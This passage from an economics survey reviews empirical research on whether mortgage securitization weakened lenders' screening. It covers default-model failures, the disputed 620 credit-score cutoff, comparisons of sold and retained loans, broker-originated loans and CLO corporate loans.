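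The distance was even greater in the mortgage chain. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), a draft of an article published in 2015, studies what happened to subprime loans as selling them became normal. The share of new subprime loans that were securitized rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006, according to the industry figures used in the paper.

They start from a model in which the lender sees a borrower's hard information for free and can pay to learn more. The lender has a fixed chance of having to keep each loan, which plays the same role as the share s in the screening condition. A lender that expects to sell nearly every loan therefore stops paying to learn more. Borrowers with excellent records are unaffected, since the lender had no reason to investigate them further.

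Rajan and colleagues tested this on a commercial database of securitized subprime loans made from 1997 to 2006. The borrower's FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the house's value) explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. The spread of interest rates among borrowers with the same score also shrank, by about 6.8% a year for scores from 500 to 599 and by about 2.5% a year for higher scores.

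Lenders were evidently treating borrowers with similar figures more alike. Some of the earlier variation in treatment may have come from haggling or prejudice, so this does not prove that lenders had lost anything valuable. But if all of the variation had come from those sources, removing it should not have made defaults harder to predict.

To see whether it did, Rajan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to loans made from 1997 to 2000. The model estimated the chance of default within two years from the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan and level of documentation. When they applied it to later loans, it predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006, and the errors grew. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, while the model had predicted about 6%. The table gives the average gap between actual and predicted default rates, in percentage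 points.

| Year of loan | Model fitted to 1997–2000 loans | Model refitted on all earlier years | Refitted model that also knows later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The most obvious objection is that falling house prices caused the errors. For the last column, Rajan and colleagues therefore gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. This removed about 60% of the remaining error for loans made in 2006. Falling prices cannot explain the errors for loans made up to 2004, because national prices were still higher two years later.

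The errors also varied by type of loan, mostly as the theory predicts. They were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Among loans made in 2006, a score 70 points higher was associated with an error about a third smaller. Low-documentation and full-documentation loans made in 2001 and 2002 had similar errors, but from 2003 the errors were substantially larger for low-documentation loans. Both kinds of loan were common in much the same zip codes, so local slumps should have affected both. In the test at a credit score of 620, the effect likewise appears only in low-documentation loans.

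As a check, Rajan and colleagues used the earliest loans to predict defaults on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, when securitization was still fairly uncommon. The average error was close to zero, so such a model could predict defaults from one year to the next while lenders' habits stayed the same.

### Why a longer record would not have helped

Rajan and colleagues describe this as a Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical pattern in past behavior may no longer hold once people face new rules or incentives, because the pattern depended on how they behaved under the old ones.

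Suppose that 100 applicants have the same credit score and the same loan-to-value ratio. Eighty of them have a 5% chance of default, and the other 20 have a 40% chance. A lender that expects to keep its loans talks to all 100 and rejects the 20, so 5% of its borrowers default. A lender that sells all its loans accepts all 100, and 12% of them default. The score is as accurate as before for each applicant, but a model fitted to the first lender's records would predict a 5% default rate for the second lender's loans, because those records include only people whom the lender had also questioned and approved.

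More historical data would not have solved this, and Rajan and colleagues point out that it could make the error worse by adding more loans from the period of careful lending. Refitting the model every year helps, as the table shows, but the model still lags because it takes up to two years to see whether a loan defaults, and lenders were still changing how they lent. Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60% in November 2007, long after the loans made in 2005 and 2006 had been sold.

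An investor or rating agency that relied on a model fitted to older loans would have assumed, without noticing, that lenders still screened as they used to. This is one possible explanation for why investors paid as though lenders were still checking. Rajan and colleagues looked for signs that the rating agencies had allowed for the decline in screening. If they had, the pools with the largest model errors should have had thicker layers of lower tranches protecting the AAA investors. The relationship was weak at best. The agencies may have missed the decline, or seen it and ignored it.

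### The case for standardized data, and other explanations

Lenders adopted credit scores for reasons besides making loans easier to sell. Scores are cheap and apply the same test to every borrower, whereas an officer's impression can reflect favoritism as well as insight. Liberti and Mian considered whether local managers in Argentina relied on subjective grades to favor their friends, but found no ownership ties between borrowers and the bank's officers. Rajan and colleagues themselves cite a study of subprime car loans in which dealerships became more profitable after the lender made better use of hard information. The lender turned away the riskiest borrowers and offered better terms to the safest. Better records also let lenders serve customers farther away. The average distance between small American firms and their bankers grew from 16 miles in the 1970s to 68 miles in the 1990s, according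 to research that Stein cites.

Because of these gains, losing soft information is not always a mistake. If an interview costs $400 and prevents only $300 of losses, the lender should drop it. The prediction errors suggest that lenders had been learning something useful, but not that it was worth the cost. Either way, investors overpaid if they priced the loans as though the interviews had continued.

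It is also uncertain how much of the error came from lost soft information. The data don't record soft information, so Rajan and colleagues infer its loss from what the recorded variables fail to explain. They define it broadly enough to include an inflated appraisal that a careful lender would have caught. False data in loan files would produce much the same pattern, with the largest errors on the loans with the least documentation. A lender's failure to check for false data counts as weaker screening, but falsification by the lender itself is a separate problem.

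The evidence is weaker for two other explanations. One is that cheaper funding led lenders to accept riskier borrowers with the same scores. If so, lenders should have charged the riskier borrowers more, which would have widened the spread of interest rates, but the spread narrowed. The other is that borrowers learned to inflate their scores temporarily. Rajan and colleagues checked this with data on a second set of loans that included borrowers' scores after the loan was made. They found that sudden drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, for whom the model's errors were smallest.

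A harder problem is that the main evidence compares earlier loans with later ones, and much else changed over those years. Rajan and colleagues had no figures on how many loans each lender sold, so they could not show that the lenders that sold most had the largest prediction errors. Their database contains only loans that reached investors, so defaults in it would rise if lenders became less choosy about which loans to sell, even if screening had not changed. Default models have also failed badly in a period with almost no private securitization, so a model's failure does not prove that selling loans caused it. A sharper test would compare borrowers who applied at the same time with nearly identical files but whose loans were not equally easy to sell.

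## The test at a credit score of 620

Borrowers with FICO scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky. If lenders make many more loans at 621, or if those loans default more often, somebody has probably treated the two groups differently. A regression discontinuity study fits one smooth curve to the outcomes below a cutoff and another to the outcomes above it, then measures the gap between the curves at the cutoff. The gap shows the effect of a particular treatment only if nothing else changes there.

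Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) used this method in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* to test whether lenders screened borrowers less when they could sell the loan more easily. In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, warned lenders that a score below 620 meant high risk. The paper's December 2008 draft argues that investors in subprime securities later adopted 620 as a rule of thumb and were more willing to buy loans just above it. A lender considering an applicant at 619 would then have been more likely to have to keep the loan, and so would have had more reason to look beyond the score.

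### More loans and more defaults just above the line

Keys and colleagues used a commercial database that covers over 90% of securitized subprime loans. They studied home-purchase loans made from 2001 to 2006, about 1.1 million with low documentation and 1.6 million with full documentation. They expected the effect mainly in low-documentation loans, where a lender has to rely more on soft information.

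The number of securitized low-documentation loans roughly doubled at 620. In 2005, for example, the fitted curves jumped by about 1,720 loans at that score, compared with an average of about 1,150 loans per score. FICO scores in the whole population follow a smooth curve, so the jump was not due to more people having a score of 620. Keys and colleagues also repeated the calculation with every other score as an imaginary cutoff, and the jump at 620 was far outside the range of the other results.

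Loans just above the line then performed worse than those just below it, although their borrowers had slightly better scores. Among loans made in 2005, the share at least 60 days late about a year later was 2.3 percentage points higher just above 620 than just below, compared with an average of 7.8% across all scores. For 2006 loans, the gap was 4.4 points and the average was 15.5%. For 2001 loans, the gap was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's main result comes from a separate comparison of individual loans with scores of 615–619 and 620–624. Loans just above the line defaulted 10–25% more often, after controlling for the interest rate, the loan-to-value ratio and the borrower's neighborhood.

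Keys and colleagues checked several other explanations. If lenders had offered different terms above 620, they might have attracted different borrowers, but interest rates and loan-to-value ratios hardly changed there. The average income and house value in borrowers' zip codes did not jump either. Lenders might also have kept their best loans and sold the rest, which would be adverse selection rather than weaker screening. To test this, Keys and colleagues looked only at independent lenders, which had no deposits and little capital and so sold practically all their loans. Their loans just below 620 were still about 15% less likely to default after a year than those just above it.

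In this database, the number of fully documented loans roughly doubled at 600 rather than at 620. The credit bureaus and Fannie Mae treated 600 as a warning line for such loans. Defaults showed no statistically significant jump there. Keys and colleagues conclude that the lender had less to gain from soft information when it already had proof of income and assets. However, the fully documented loans may have had a smaller effect rather than none. For loans 60 days late, the estimated jump was 1.0 percentage point for fully documented loans at 600 and 1.9 points for low-documentation loans at 620. The gap was wider for loans 90 days late, at 0.6 and 2.8 points.

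### Two state laws that made loans harder to sell

Lenders might have used 620 for reasons unrelated to loan sales. To rule this out, Keys and colleagues studied Georgia and New Jersey, which passed strict laws against predatory lending (Georgia in 2002, New Jersey in 2003). The laws let borrowers hold the buyer of a loan liable for what the original lender had done. Rating agencies became reluctant to rate pools containing such loans, and both states later weakened their laws. If 620 mattered only because of loan sales, the jumps at that score should have shrunk in both states while the laws were in force.

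The jump in the number of securitized loans fell by about 95%, from 212 to 11. The average number of loans per score also fell, from 150 to 16, partly because the laws were in force for only a few months. Relative to that average, the jump fell by about half.

The results for defaults are harder to interpret. While the laws were in force, loans just above 620 defaulted less often than loans just below. The rest of the time, the two groups defaulted about equally often. Keys and colleagues emphasize that loans above the line defaulted relatively more often without the laws, which fits their theory. But Bubb and Kaufman point out in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* that the theory also predicts more defaults above the line in normal times and no gap under the laws. The estimates were also barely statistically significant.

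Bubb and Kaufman add that the legislators wanted to reduce defaults directly. Georgia's law, for instance, barred certain high-cost loans unless the lender reasonably believed the borrower could make the payments. Such a rule would affect lending most where lenders had been least careful, so it could shrink the gap at 620 even if loan sales had not caused the gap. The laws are therefore a poor test of why lenders used the cutoff.

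### What Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to do

Bubb and Kaufman's paper (issued in 2009, revised in 2011 and published in a journal in 2014) gives a different history of the number 620. In 1995 Freddie Mac sent lenders a letter that set out three levels of review. For a score above 660, a basic review was enough. From 620 to 660, the lender had to examine the borrower's whole credit history. Below 620, it had to be cautious and do "a particularly detailed review". Fannie Mae issued similar instructions. Both companies would still buy loans below 620 if the lender found good reasons to approve them.

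Lenders that sold to the two companies had to follow these instructions under their contracts. The companies also built the cutoffs into their underwriting software, which most lenders used. The software either recommended approval, which was usually final, or referred the application to a person. That person might ask about unusual sources of income or a recent missed payment, or interview the applicant. A borrower at 619 was more likely to get this scrutiny than one at 620. Lenders also used the software for loans they meant to keep or sell to private securitizers.

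Bubb and Kaufman argue that lenders screened more below 620 because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told them to. They find Keys and colleagues' interpretation implausible because it requires that private investors followed advice addressed to lenders, while the lenders responded only to the investors.

They also show why a lender that kept every loan might want a cutoff. A closer look at an applicant has a fixed cost, c, because the lender either holds an interview or does not. Suppose that the applicant's chance of default is p, that a closer look catches a would-be defaulter with probability k, and that a default costs L. The closer look is worthwhile if

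p × k × L ≥ c.

The chance of default falls smoothly as the score rises. At some score, the benefit of investigating applicants drops below the cost, and the lender stops investigating. Just above that score, it approves some defaulters it would have caught just below, so the number of loans and the default rate both jump. These jumps occur even though the lender has sold no loans and is behaving sensibly.

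This model explains why there is a cutoff better than it explains the size of the jumps. At the cutoff, the closer look saves only as much as it costs, so the share of applicants the lender rejects as a result, p × k, equals c ÷ L. If the look costs $400 and a default costs $80,000, that share is 0.5%, too small to make the number of loans double at 620. In real reviews, lenders probably also turned away many people who would have repaid. Bubb and Kaufman regard 620 as an imperfect rule of thumb, since a single number could not be the best cutoff for every lender and every kind of loan.

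### Jumps in defaults without a jump in sales

The subprime database contains only securitized loans, which limits what we can conclude from the doubling at 620. Suppose 1,000 people apply with a score of 619 and another 1,000 with a score of 620, and a lender approves 300 at 619 and 600 at 620. If it sells 90% of its loans at both scores, the database will contain 270 loans at 619 and 540 at 620. The number of sold loans has doubled, but the lender's chance of keeping any given loan is still 10%, so under the screening condition its reason to screen has not changed.

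Bubb and Kaufman therefore used mortgage servicers' data, which include loans that lenders kept and cover more than half of all outstanding US mortgages. A loan counts as in default if it became at least 61 days late within 36 months, or within 18 months for loans made in 2008 and 2009. Conforming loans are small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, and jumbo loans are larger. The table gives the jumps at 620, with changes in default and sale rates in percentage points.

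| Loans | Change in number of loans | Change in default rate (rate just below 620) | Change in share sold (share just below 620) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming, 2003–07 | +36% | +3.3 (23.2%) | −0.6 (93.5%) |
| Jumbo, 2003–07 | +84% | +3.4 (31.2%) | +2.0 (80.7%) |
| Low-documentation, 2003–07 | +54% | +7.9 (22.4%) | −0.9 (91.7%) |
| Full-documentation, 2003–07 | +34% | +0.9 (25.2%) | −0.4 (93.4%) |
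| All loans, 2008 to mid-2009 | +45% | +0.7 (13.4%) | +0.2 (97.4%) |

At a score of 620, the number of loans and the default rate jump in every group, but the share sold rises noticeably only for jumbo loans. So something other than the chance of selling a loan must have made lenders less careful above 620. The same pattern appears at 660, the other cutoff in Freddie Mac's letter.

We can also use these figures to estimate how much the extra scrutiny achieved. If every conforming borrower approved just below 620 would also have been approved just above it, the additional borrowers approved above the line must have defaulted about 36% of the time, compared with 23% for the others. Most of the people the closer review kept out would therefore have paid on time for at least three years, but they were much more likely to default than those it approved.

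The jumps at 620 also continued after the private market collapsed. Private securitizers issued $1,146 billion of mortgage securities in 2006 and only $58 billion in 2008, but the jump in the number of loans grew steadily from the late 1990s and was largest in 2009 and 2010. In 2008 and 2009, lenders securitized virtually all loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration and the Veterans Administration, whatever the borrower's score, but the number of those loans still rose by about 40% at 620, and their default rate rose by 0.9 percentage points.

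This later evidence shows that a cutoff can exist without private buyers, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the cutoff in 2005, because lenders were also changing their own rules after the crash. *The Effects of Mortgage Credit Availability* (Laufer and Paciorek, 2017) documents that lenders introduced progressively higher minimum credit scores.

The 2009 version of Bubb and Kaufman's paper estimated that the share of jumbo loans sold rose by about five percentage points at 620. It proposed that buyers were responding to lenders, leaving more loans in their hands where screening was most needed so that they would have a reason to screen. The 2011 version lowered the estimate to two points and put less weight on this idea. Still, because buyers may respond to lenders in this way, even a clear jump in sales at 620 would not establish whether buyers or lenders changed their behavior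 first.

### The reply and the facts still in dispute

The four economists who devised the test replied in an unpublished 2010 paper, *620 FICO, Take II*. They argued that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one for loans that only Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would buy and another for loans that only private securitizers would buy. In their view, only private buyers used the rule of thumb at 620, and only for low-documentation loans. When they separated the markets, they found that only those loans showed jumps in both defaults and the chance of sale.

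Bubb and Kaufman (2011) answered in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* that the two markets overlapped. In their conforming sample, 18% of loans had belonged at different times to a private securitizer and to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Other loans must have attracted both kinds of buyer without changing hands between them, so the true overlap was larger. A lender deciding whether to screen would have cared about the chance of selling the loan to any buyer.

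They also object to studying low-documentation loans separately. Asking for proof of income is itself a form of screening, and the share of low-documentation loans jumps at 620. For example, a lender may ask a doubtful applicant at 619 for tax returns but approve a similar applicant at 620 without them. If both default, only the second counts as a low-documentation default. The gap at 620 would then partly reflect how lenders sorted borrowers between the two kinds of loan.

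Neither side's sample quite fits the question. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had bought about 59% of the low-documentation loans in Bubb and Kaufman's data within six months, so a jump in the chance of selling to private buyers could be hard to see. Jumbo loans avoid this problem because the two companies could not buy them, but these loans averaged about $655,000, more than three times the average low-documentation loan in the subprime database.

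The two sides also disagree about what the data contain. The table lists the main differences. Its figures from the 2010 reply are taken from Bubb and Kaufman's account of it.

| Question | Keys and colleagues | Bubb and Kaufman |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chance of sale rise at 620? | Yes, for low-documentation loans in the private market; by 1.7 percentage points at one lender | Not for conforming loans or for low-documentation loans as a whole; by 2 points for jumbo loans |
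| Do loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show jumps at 620? | No | Yes, in both number and defaults |
| How much sooner do private-market low-documentation loans sell above 620? | 1.1 months, corrected from 1.9 | 0.61 months |
| Do loan terms change at 620? | No | Yes, including loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios |
| Did the state laws reduce sales? | Yes, judging by the number of securitized loans | No, judging by the share of loans sold |

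Some of these differences come from different data or measures, but the results for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac directly contradict each other. Bubb and Kaufman know of no reason for the discrepancy. They asked for the code behind the other side's results for these loans and its estimates of the time to sale, but did not receive it.

Even the jumps in loan sales that the reply reports are small compared with the jumps in defaults they are meant to explain. At the single lender, the chance of sale rose by 1.7 percentage points from over 90%, while the default rate rose by 10 points from about 12%. Suppose the lender kept 10% of its loans just below 620 and 8.3% just above. A check that prevents $3,200 of losses would then save the lender $320 below the line and about $266 above it. Such a check would be worth making at 619 but not at 620 only if it cost between $266 and $320.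 Many checks would have to fall within that narrow range to produce such a large jump in defaults.

The time a loan takes to sell might also matter, because a lender that waits longer for a buyer bears more of the early defaults, even if it eventually sells the loan. Bubb and Kaufman found the largest gap in their own samples among jumbo loans, where they estimate that loans below 620 took about three weeks longer to sell. But only 0.63% of loans near the cutoff defaulted in that extra time, compared with about 31% over three years.

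The reply's best argument may be that the share of loans sold is too narrow a measure. An independent lender has to sell nearly every loan it makes. If buyers lose interest in loans below 620, such a lender will make fewer of them and choose them more carefully, but it will still sell nearly all the loans it makes. The share sold would then stay the same even though buyers had caused the lender to screen more carefully. The same could have happened in Georgia and New Jersey, where lenders may never have made some loans because nobody would buy them.

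The alternative is to count the securitized loans. The reply argues for this measure because it reflects everything that makes loans easier to sell. Bubb and Kaufman show the danger of this by applying the same method to loans that lenders kept. At 620, the number of kept loans jumps by about 40% and their default rate by 6.5 percentage points. By the same reasoning, these figures would prove that keeping loans makes lenders careless. A jump in the count could mean either that buyers want more loans or that lenders approve more.

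Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) maintain the original conclusion in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*. They study both prime loans (those made to borrowers with good credit) and subprime loans, and they include loans that banks kept. They find the effect only in low-documentation subprime loans, and attribute it to both the chance of selling a loan and the time the sale takes. Their claim is therefore narrower than the claim that selling mortgages made lenders careless in general.

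Neither database contains rejected applications or a record of what lenders checked, so both sides infer screening from the number of loans and how they performed. There is strong evidence that lenders had their own instructions to treat 620 as a threshold, so the jump in defaults there is not reliable evidence of how loan sales affected screening. Sales may still have contributed, particularly where private securitizers were the only buyers, but this test cannot measure how much.

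Bubb and Kaufman list several papers that had already relied on the disputed reading of the cutoff, including Rajan, Seru and Vig's study of default models and *Financial regulation and securitization* by Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009). The 2009 paper used differences in how easily lenders could sell loans to argue that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. The 2010 paper remains influential, with 841 citations from critics as well as supporters in the EconPapers index by July 2025.

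### What the cutoff can show about a single link

If Keys and colleagues are right and the whole gap at 620 came from easier sales, the test shows that lenders took less care over low-documentation borrowers with scores near 620 when they could sell the loans more easily. It doesn't show how lenders would have screened borrowers if they couldn't sell loans at all. Lenders sold most of the loans on both sides of 620, so they may have cut back their screening on both sides, and the gap would not include any reduction that the two sides shared.

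The gap at 620 also could not be scaled up to explain the crisis. Among the low-documentation loans in the subprime database, the average default rate about a year after the loan rose from 5.3% for loans made in 2001 to 15.5% for those made in 2006. The gap at 620 was 4.4 points in 2006, but house prices and many other conditions had changed since 2001.

Easier sales could also raise defaults without weakening lenders' incentives to screen. If investors will pay more for loans above 620, lenders can profitably approve riskier borrowers there, even if they screen as carefully as investors would wish. Bubb and Kaufman point out that the test cannot separate this from moral hazard. Investors who knew about the extra risk would have wanted a higher interest rate, yet Keys and colleagues found nearly equal rates on both sides of the line, which they call puzzling. Bubb and Kaufman found a rise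 in rates of about 0.06 percentage points for conforming loans, which is small compared with the jump in defaults.

The result would also apply only to the start of the chain. The data do not show whether a broker stopped calling employers or a lender stopped reading files, so the test treats the two as one link. It does not measure how carefully the securitizer, the rating agencies or the investors checked, or whether carelessness at one link led to more at the next.

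If Bubb and Kaufman are right, the cutoff is evidence that a powerful buyer can make a lender screen loans it will sell. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote the instructions, supplied the software and inspected samples of loan files, taking larger samples just below 620. They could also stop buying from a lender that ignored the rules, as Fannie Mae did with New Century in March 2007. A buyer with a smaller share of the market could not threaten a lender in the same way. The jumps at 620 show only that lenders followed an instruction about which borrowers to examine more closely, so they leave open whether lenders examined those borrowers well enough.

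## Comparisons of loans that were sold with loans that were kept

A more direct approach than the test at 620 is to compare banks that sold many of their mortgages with banks that sold few, or to compare one bank's sold loans with the ones it kept. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a bank may hold a loan by choice or because nobody would buy it.

### Banks caught by the 2007 freeze

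Banks that make loans for resale normally sell them within two or three quarters, so most of the later defaults never appear in their accounts. In mid-2007 many buyers suddenly withdrew, and banks had to keep loans they had meant to sell. *Originate-to-Distribute Model and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Purnanandam, 2010) uses this change to test whether banks had screened those loans less carefully. If they had, the banks that relied most on selling should have reported the largest rise in defaults over the following months.

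From the third quarter of 2006, US banks with sizable mortgage sales had to report how many home loans they made for resale and how many they sold. Purnanandam followed these banks until early 2008 and ranked them by how much they had lent for resale before the freeze, relative to the mortgages on their books. The top and bottom thirds started with similar rates of mortgage write-offs. By the end of the period, the rate had risen fivefold in the top third and two- to threefold in the bottom third.

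The top third might have lent in worse places or to weaker borrowers. Purnanandam therefore paired 180 banks that lent heavily for resale with banks that did little. The banks in each pair were similar in size, lent mainly in the same state, and had borrowers with similar incomes and loan-to-income ratios. In this sample, the default rate of a bank one standard deviation higher in lending for resale rose by about 0.45 percentage points more, roughly a third of the median rate. The data lacked credit scores, so Purnanandam also matched banks on the interest rates they charged on high-cost loans, because banks should have priced in any risk they noticed. The effect was still 0.38 percentage points.

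These figures may overstate how carelessly the banks had lent. Some buyers remained after the freeze, and if they took the best loans, the banks were left with the worst. The default rate also covers all of each bank's mortgages. A bank stuck with unsold loans held more loans from 2006 and 2007, and loans from those years defaulted unusually often everywhere.

Another of Purnanandam's results avoids both problems, because it concerns the interest rates banks set when they made the loans. Among high-cost loans to borrowers who looked alike on paper, rates varied 17–28% less at banks that lent more for resale. Rajan and colleagues had found the same narrowing over time, while Purnanandam found it by comparing banks. The smaller variation suggests that these banks made fewer distinctions among borrowers, though it doesn't show how many defaults this caused.

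Purnanandam also found that lending for resale predicted later defaults most strongly at banks with little capital. Holmstrom and Tirole's model would suggest this, since these banks had less of their own money to lose. If they had been selling sound loans mainly to free capital for new lending, their loans should have been no worse than other banks' loans. However, a reckless manager might choose both to hold little capital and to lend carelessly, so requiring more capital would not necessarily have made the same banks more careful.

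### Why sold loans did better than kept ones

*Securitization and Loan Performance* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) uses the records of a single large mortgage bank. The records cover all 721,767 loans the bank made from January 2004 to February 2008, with everything it recorded about each borrower and the payments up to January 2009. The bank sold 89% of these loans. If it had used private knowledge to sell its worst loans, the sold loans should have performed worse than the ones it kept. The table shows the share of loans that fell at least 60 days behind on payments.

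| Type of loan | Sold | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the bank, full documentation | 13.7% | 10.2% |
| Made by the bank, low documentation | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Made through brokers, full documentation | 23.2% | 27.2% |
| Made through brokers, low documentation | 31.7% | 39.0% |
| All loans | 28.2% | 32.9% |

Sold loans did worse only among fully documented loans that the bank made itself, about 4% of the total. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the bank was most likely to have soft information about these loans. Among the rest, the loans the bank kept did worse.

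Yet the same paper concludes that loans the bank could sell more easily were worse when it made them. It cites a rise of about 2.7 percentage points in the chance of sale around a score of 620, and the fact that 46.8% of borrowers at 620 fell behind, compared with 41.2% at 619. This half of the argument is weaker because it depends on the disputed reading of the cutoff. The bank made 6,213 loans at 620 and only 529 at 619, and some mortgage products required a score of at least 620. The bank was therefore applying its own rules at that score, regardless of what buyers wanted.

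Both findings can be true, because investors choose which loans to buy after the lender has made them. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans of a kind that sells easily and 1,000 of a kind that doesn't. It screens the first kind less carefully, so 120 of them will default, compared with 80 of the second. Before buying, investors learn something about each loan and turn down many of the bad ones.

| | Loans made | Loans sold | Loans kept |
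|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to sell | 1,000 (12% default) | 900 (10% default) | 100 (30% default) |
| Hard to sell | 1,000 (8% default) | 500 (6% default) | 500 (10% default) |
| Total | 2,000 (10% default) | 1,400 (8.6% default) | 600 (13.3% default) |

In this invented example, the prospect of selling made the lender careless, but the sold loans still did better than the kept ones. A simple comparison of sold and kept loans can therefore hide weak screening completely.

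Buyers could know more about a loan than the bank did when it made the loan, because sales to private investors took about 60 days on average and sometimes 120. By then, buyers could see whether the borrower had missed a payment, order a new credit report and check local house prices. The bank might learn the same things, but only after it had made the loan. Many contracts also let buyers return loans that went bad soon after the sale.

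To test this explanation, Jiang and colleagues checked whether loans that were more likely to be sold than their records predicted were also less likely to go bad than predicted. They were, especially among brokered loans. Allowing for the roughly 5% of loans that became delinquent within six months removed more than half of this pattern, and allowing for house prices over those six months removed the rest. A ten-point fall in local prices over that period reduced the chance of a sale by about five percentage points.

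So adverse selection at this bank mostly worked against the lender. Buyers didn't necessarily get a bargain, since 28% of the loans they bought went bad. They also preferred low-documentation loans to others with similar figures, and became wary of them only late in the period. Jiang and colleagues had no data on sale prices, though bank officials told them the bank had not cut prices aggressively to sell loans.

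### What happened when a broker made the loan

In *Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014), the same economists use this bank's records to study the effect of an extra link in the chain. The bank grew from about 20,000 loans in the first half of 2004 to more than 154,000 in the second half of 2006, almost entirely by using outsiders to find borrowers. Some were independent brokers, who worked on commission with many lenders. Others were correspondents, who had long-term and often exclusive relationships with the bank and followed its lending guidelines. The table shows the share of each group's loans that fell at least 60 days behind.

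| Who made the loan | Full documentation | Low documentation |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | 13.2% | 18.0% |
| A correspondent | 18.9% | 29.3% |
| An independent broker | 24.6% | 33.1% |

To find out how much of the gap the bank could have foreseen, Jiang and colleagues estimated how borrowers' recorded characteristics were related to delinquency in the bank's own loans. They then applied those estimates to the outsiders' borrowers. Differences in recorded characteristics, such as credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, explained at least 90% of the gap between the bank and its correspondents, and the remainder could be due to chance. For independent brokers, these differences explained three-quarters of the gap, leaving about 3 percentage points unexplained.

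Brokers may have screened less carefully or encouraged false statements, and borrowers with hidden problems may have sought out brokers. These figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Bocian and Ernst, commenting on an early draft, called for controls for metropolitan house prices and for debt relative to income. The published version controls for house prices by state, which may miss local slumps.

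Even so, the bank could see most of the added risk in the files when it approved the loans. Brokers brought in weaker borrowers, and the bank accepted them while charging almost no extra interest. This was a failure by the bank to act on hard information, rather than a loss of soft information between broker and bank. The correspondents are also evidence that an extra link does not always bring in loans that are worse than their records suggest, at least when the outsider depends on the same lender for future business.

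By contrast, borrowers with low-documentation loans looked about as safe on paper as those with full documentation, so recorded characteristics explained almost none of the 5- to 10-point gap in delinquency between them. Borrowers with higher incomes were less likely to fall behind on fully documented loans, but on brokered low-documentation loans, those who reported higher incomes were more likely to fall behind, probably because many had exaggerated. Jiang and colleagues estimate that low-documentation borrowers who were not self-employed overstated their incomes by at least 16–19% on average. This estimate assumes that their true incomes, relative to their neighborhoods, were no higher than those of borrowers with full documentation.

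### Corporate loans that passed through a similar chain

Before 2008, corporate loans were also pooled in collateralized loan obligations, or CLOs, each of which buys pieces of a hundred or more loans and issues tranches backed by them. If selling loans always led to worse lending, it should have done so for corporate loans too. *Securitization without Adverse Selection* (Benmelech, Dlugosz and Ivashina, 2012) compared loans held partly by CLOs with other loans arranged by the same bank, controlling for the credit rating, the interest rate and other terms. It measured performance by changes in the loan's market price and rating, the cost of insuring against the borrower's default, and an estimated probability of default.

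Loans made before 2005 did no worse if CLOs held them. The results for 2005 to 2007 are mixed. In a sample based on the CLOs' later portfolios, loans held by CLOs fell further in price and were 12 percentage points more likely to be downgraded within two years, compared with an average downgrade rate of 25%. In a sample based on who held the loan when it was made, these differences were not statistically significant. Benmelech and colleagues also found no sign that banks used the CLOs they underwrote to get rid of their own worst loans, although their 2011 draft had reported that the underwriting bank's own loans did worse than the rest of the pool.

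The managers of these pools had weak incentives themselves, because most of their income was a yearly fee of about 0.4–0.5% of the pool, regardless of how the loans performed. But the bank that arranged a corporate loan usually kept a large part of it; earlier research found an average of 27%. Other banks and investors held pieces of the same loan and had their own reasons to check the borrower. The arranging bank also needed those lenders to join its next deal.

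Loan size probably helped as well. The average corporate loan in a CLO was $522 million, compared with $150,000 to $190,000 for a mortgage. Suppose a thorough check costs $100,000 and reduces the chance of default by one percentage point, and a default would destroy 30% of the loan. The check then saves about $1.6 million on average. The arranging bank needs to keep only 6.4% of the loan to meet the screening condition. A CLO with a $2.5 million piece would save $7,500, so it would have to rely on the bank.

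Benmelech and colleagues interpret their results as support for requiring sellers to keep a share, though a court later exempted the managers of most corporate loan pools (CLOs) from this requirement. The study can't show which safeguards mattered, because corporate loans had all of them at once. The arranging banks' shares shrank during the boom, when the first signs of trouble appear, but demand from other investors was also growing then. Later work points to repeat business as a possible safeguard. *Bankruptcy and Restructuring Outcomes of CLO held Loans* reports that, since the crisis, more than 85% of the loans in an average CLO have come from banks its manager had traded with in the previous five years.

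The loans outside CLOs were mostly risky loans that banks had shared with other institutional investors. If easy sales had lowered standards for all such loans, the two groups would still look alike, and this comparison would not detect the decline.

### The case that almost everyone was too optimistic

*Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) attributes the crisis mainly to a mistaken belief about house prices. It presents 12 facts as refuting the popular story that industry insiders deceived borrowers and investors. It argues that both groups made reasonable decisions given their beliefs, but expected house prices to do much better than they did. Foote and colleagues don't claim to know where that belief came from. They think the design of the mortgage market explains it no better than it explains the Dutch tulip bubble four centuries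 ago.

A lender that keeps every loan may still stop screening borrowers if it is optimistic about house prices. In the earlier mortgage example, a check that cost $400 saved the lender $3,200. If the lender expects rising prices to let it recover almost everything by selling the house, it may estimate the cost of a default at a tenth of the earlier figure. It would then expect the check to save only $320 and would skip it. Careless lending alone therefore doesn't show that lenders were careless because they sold their loans.

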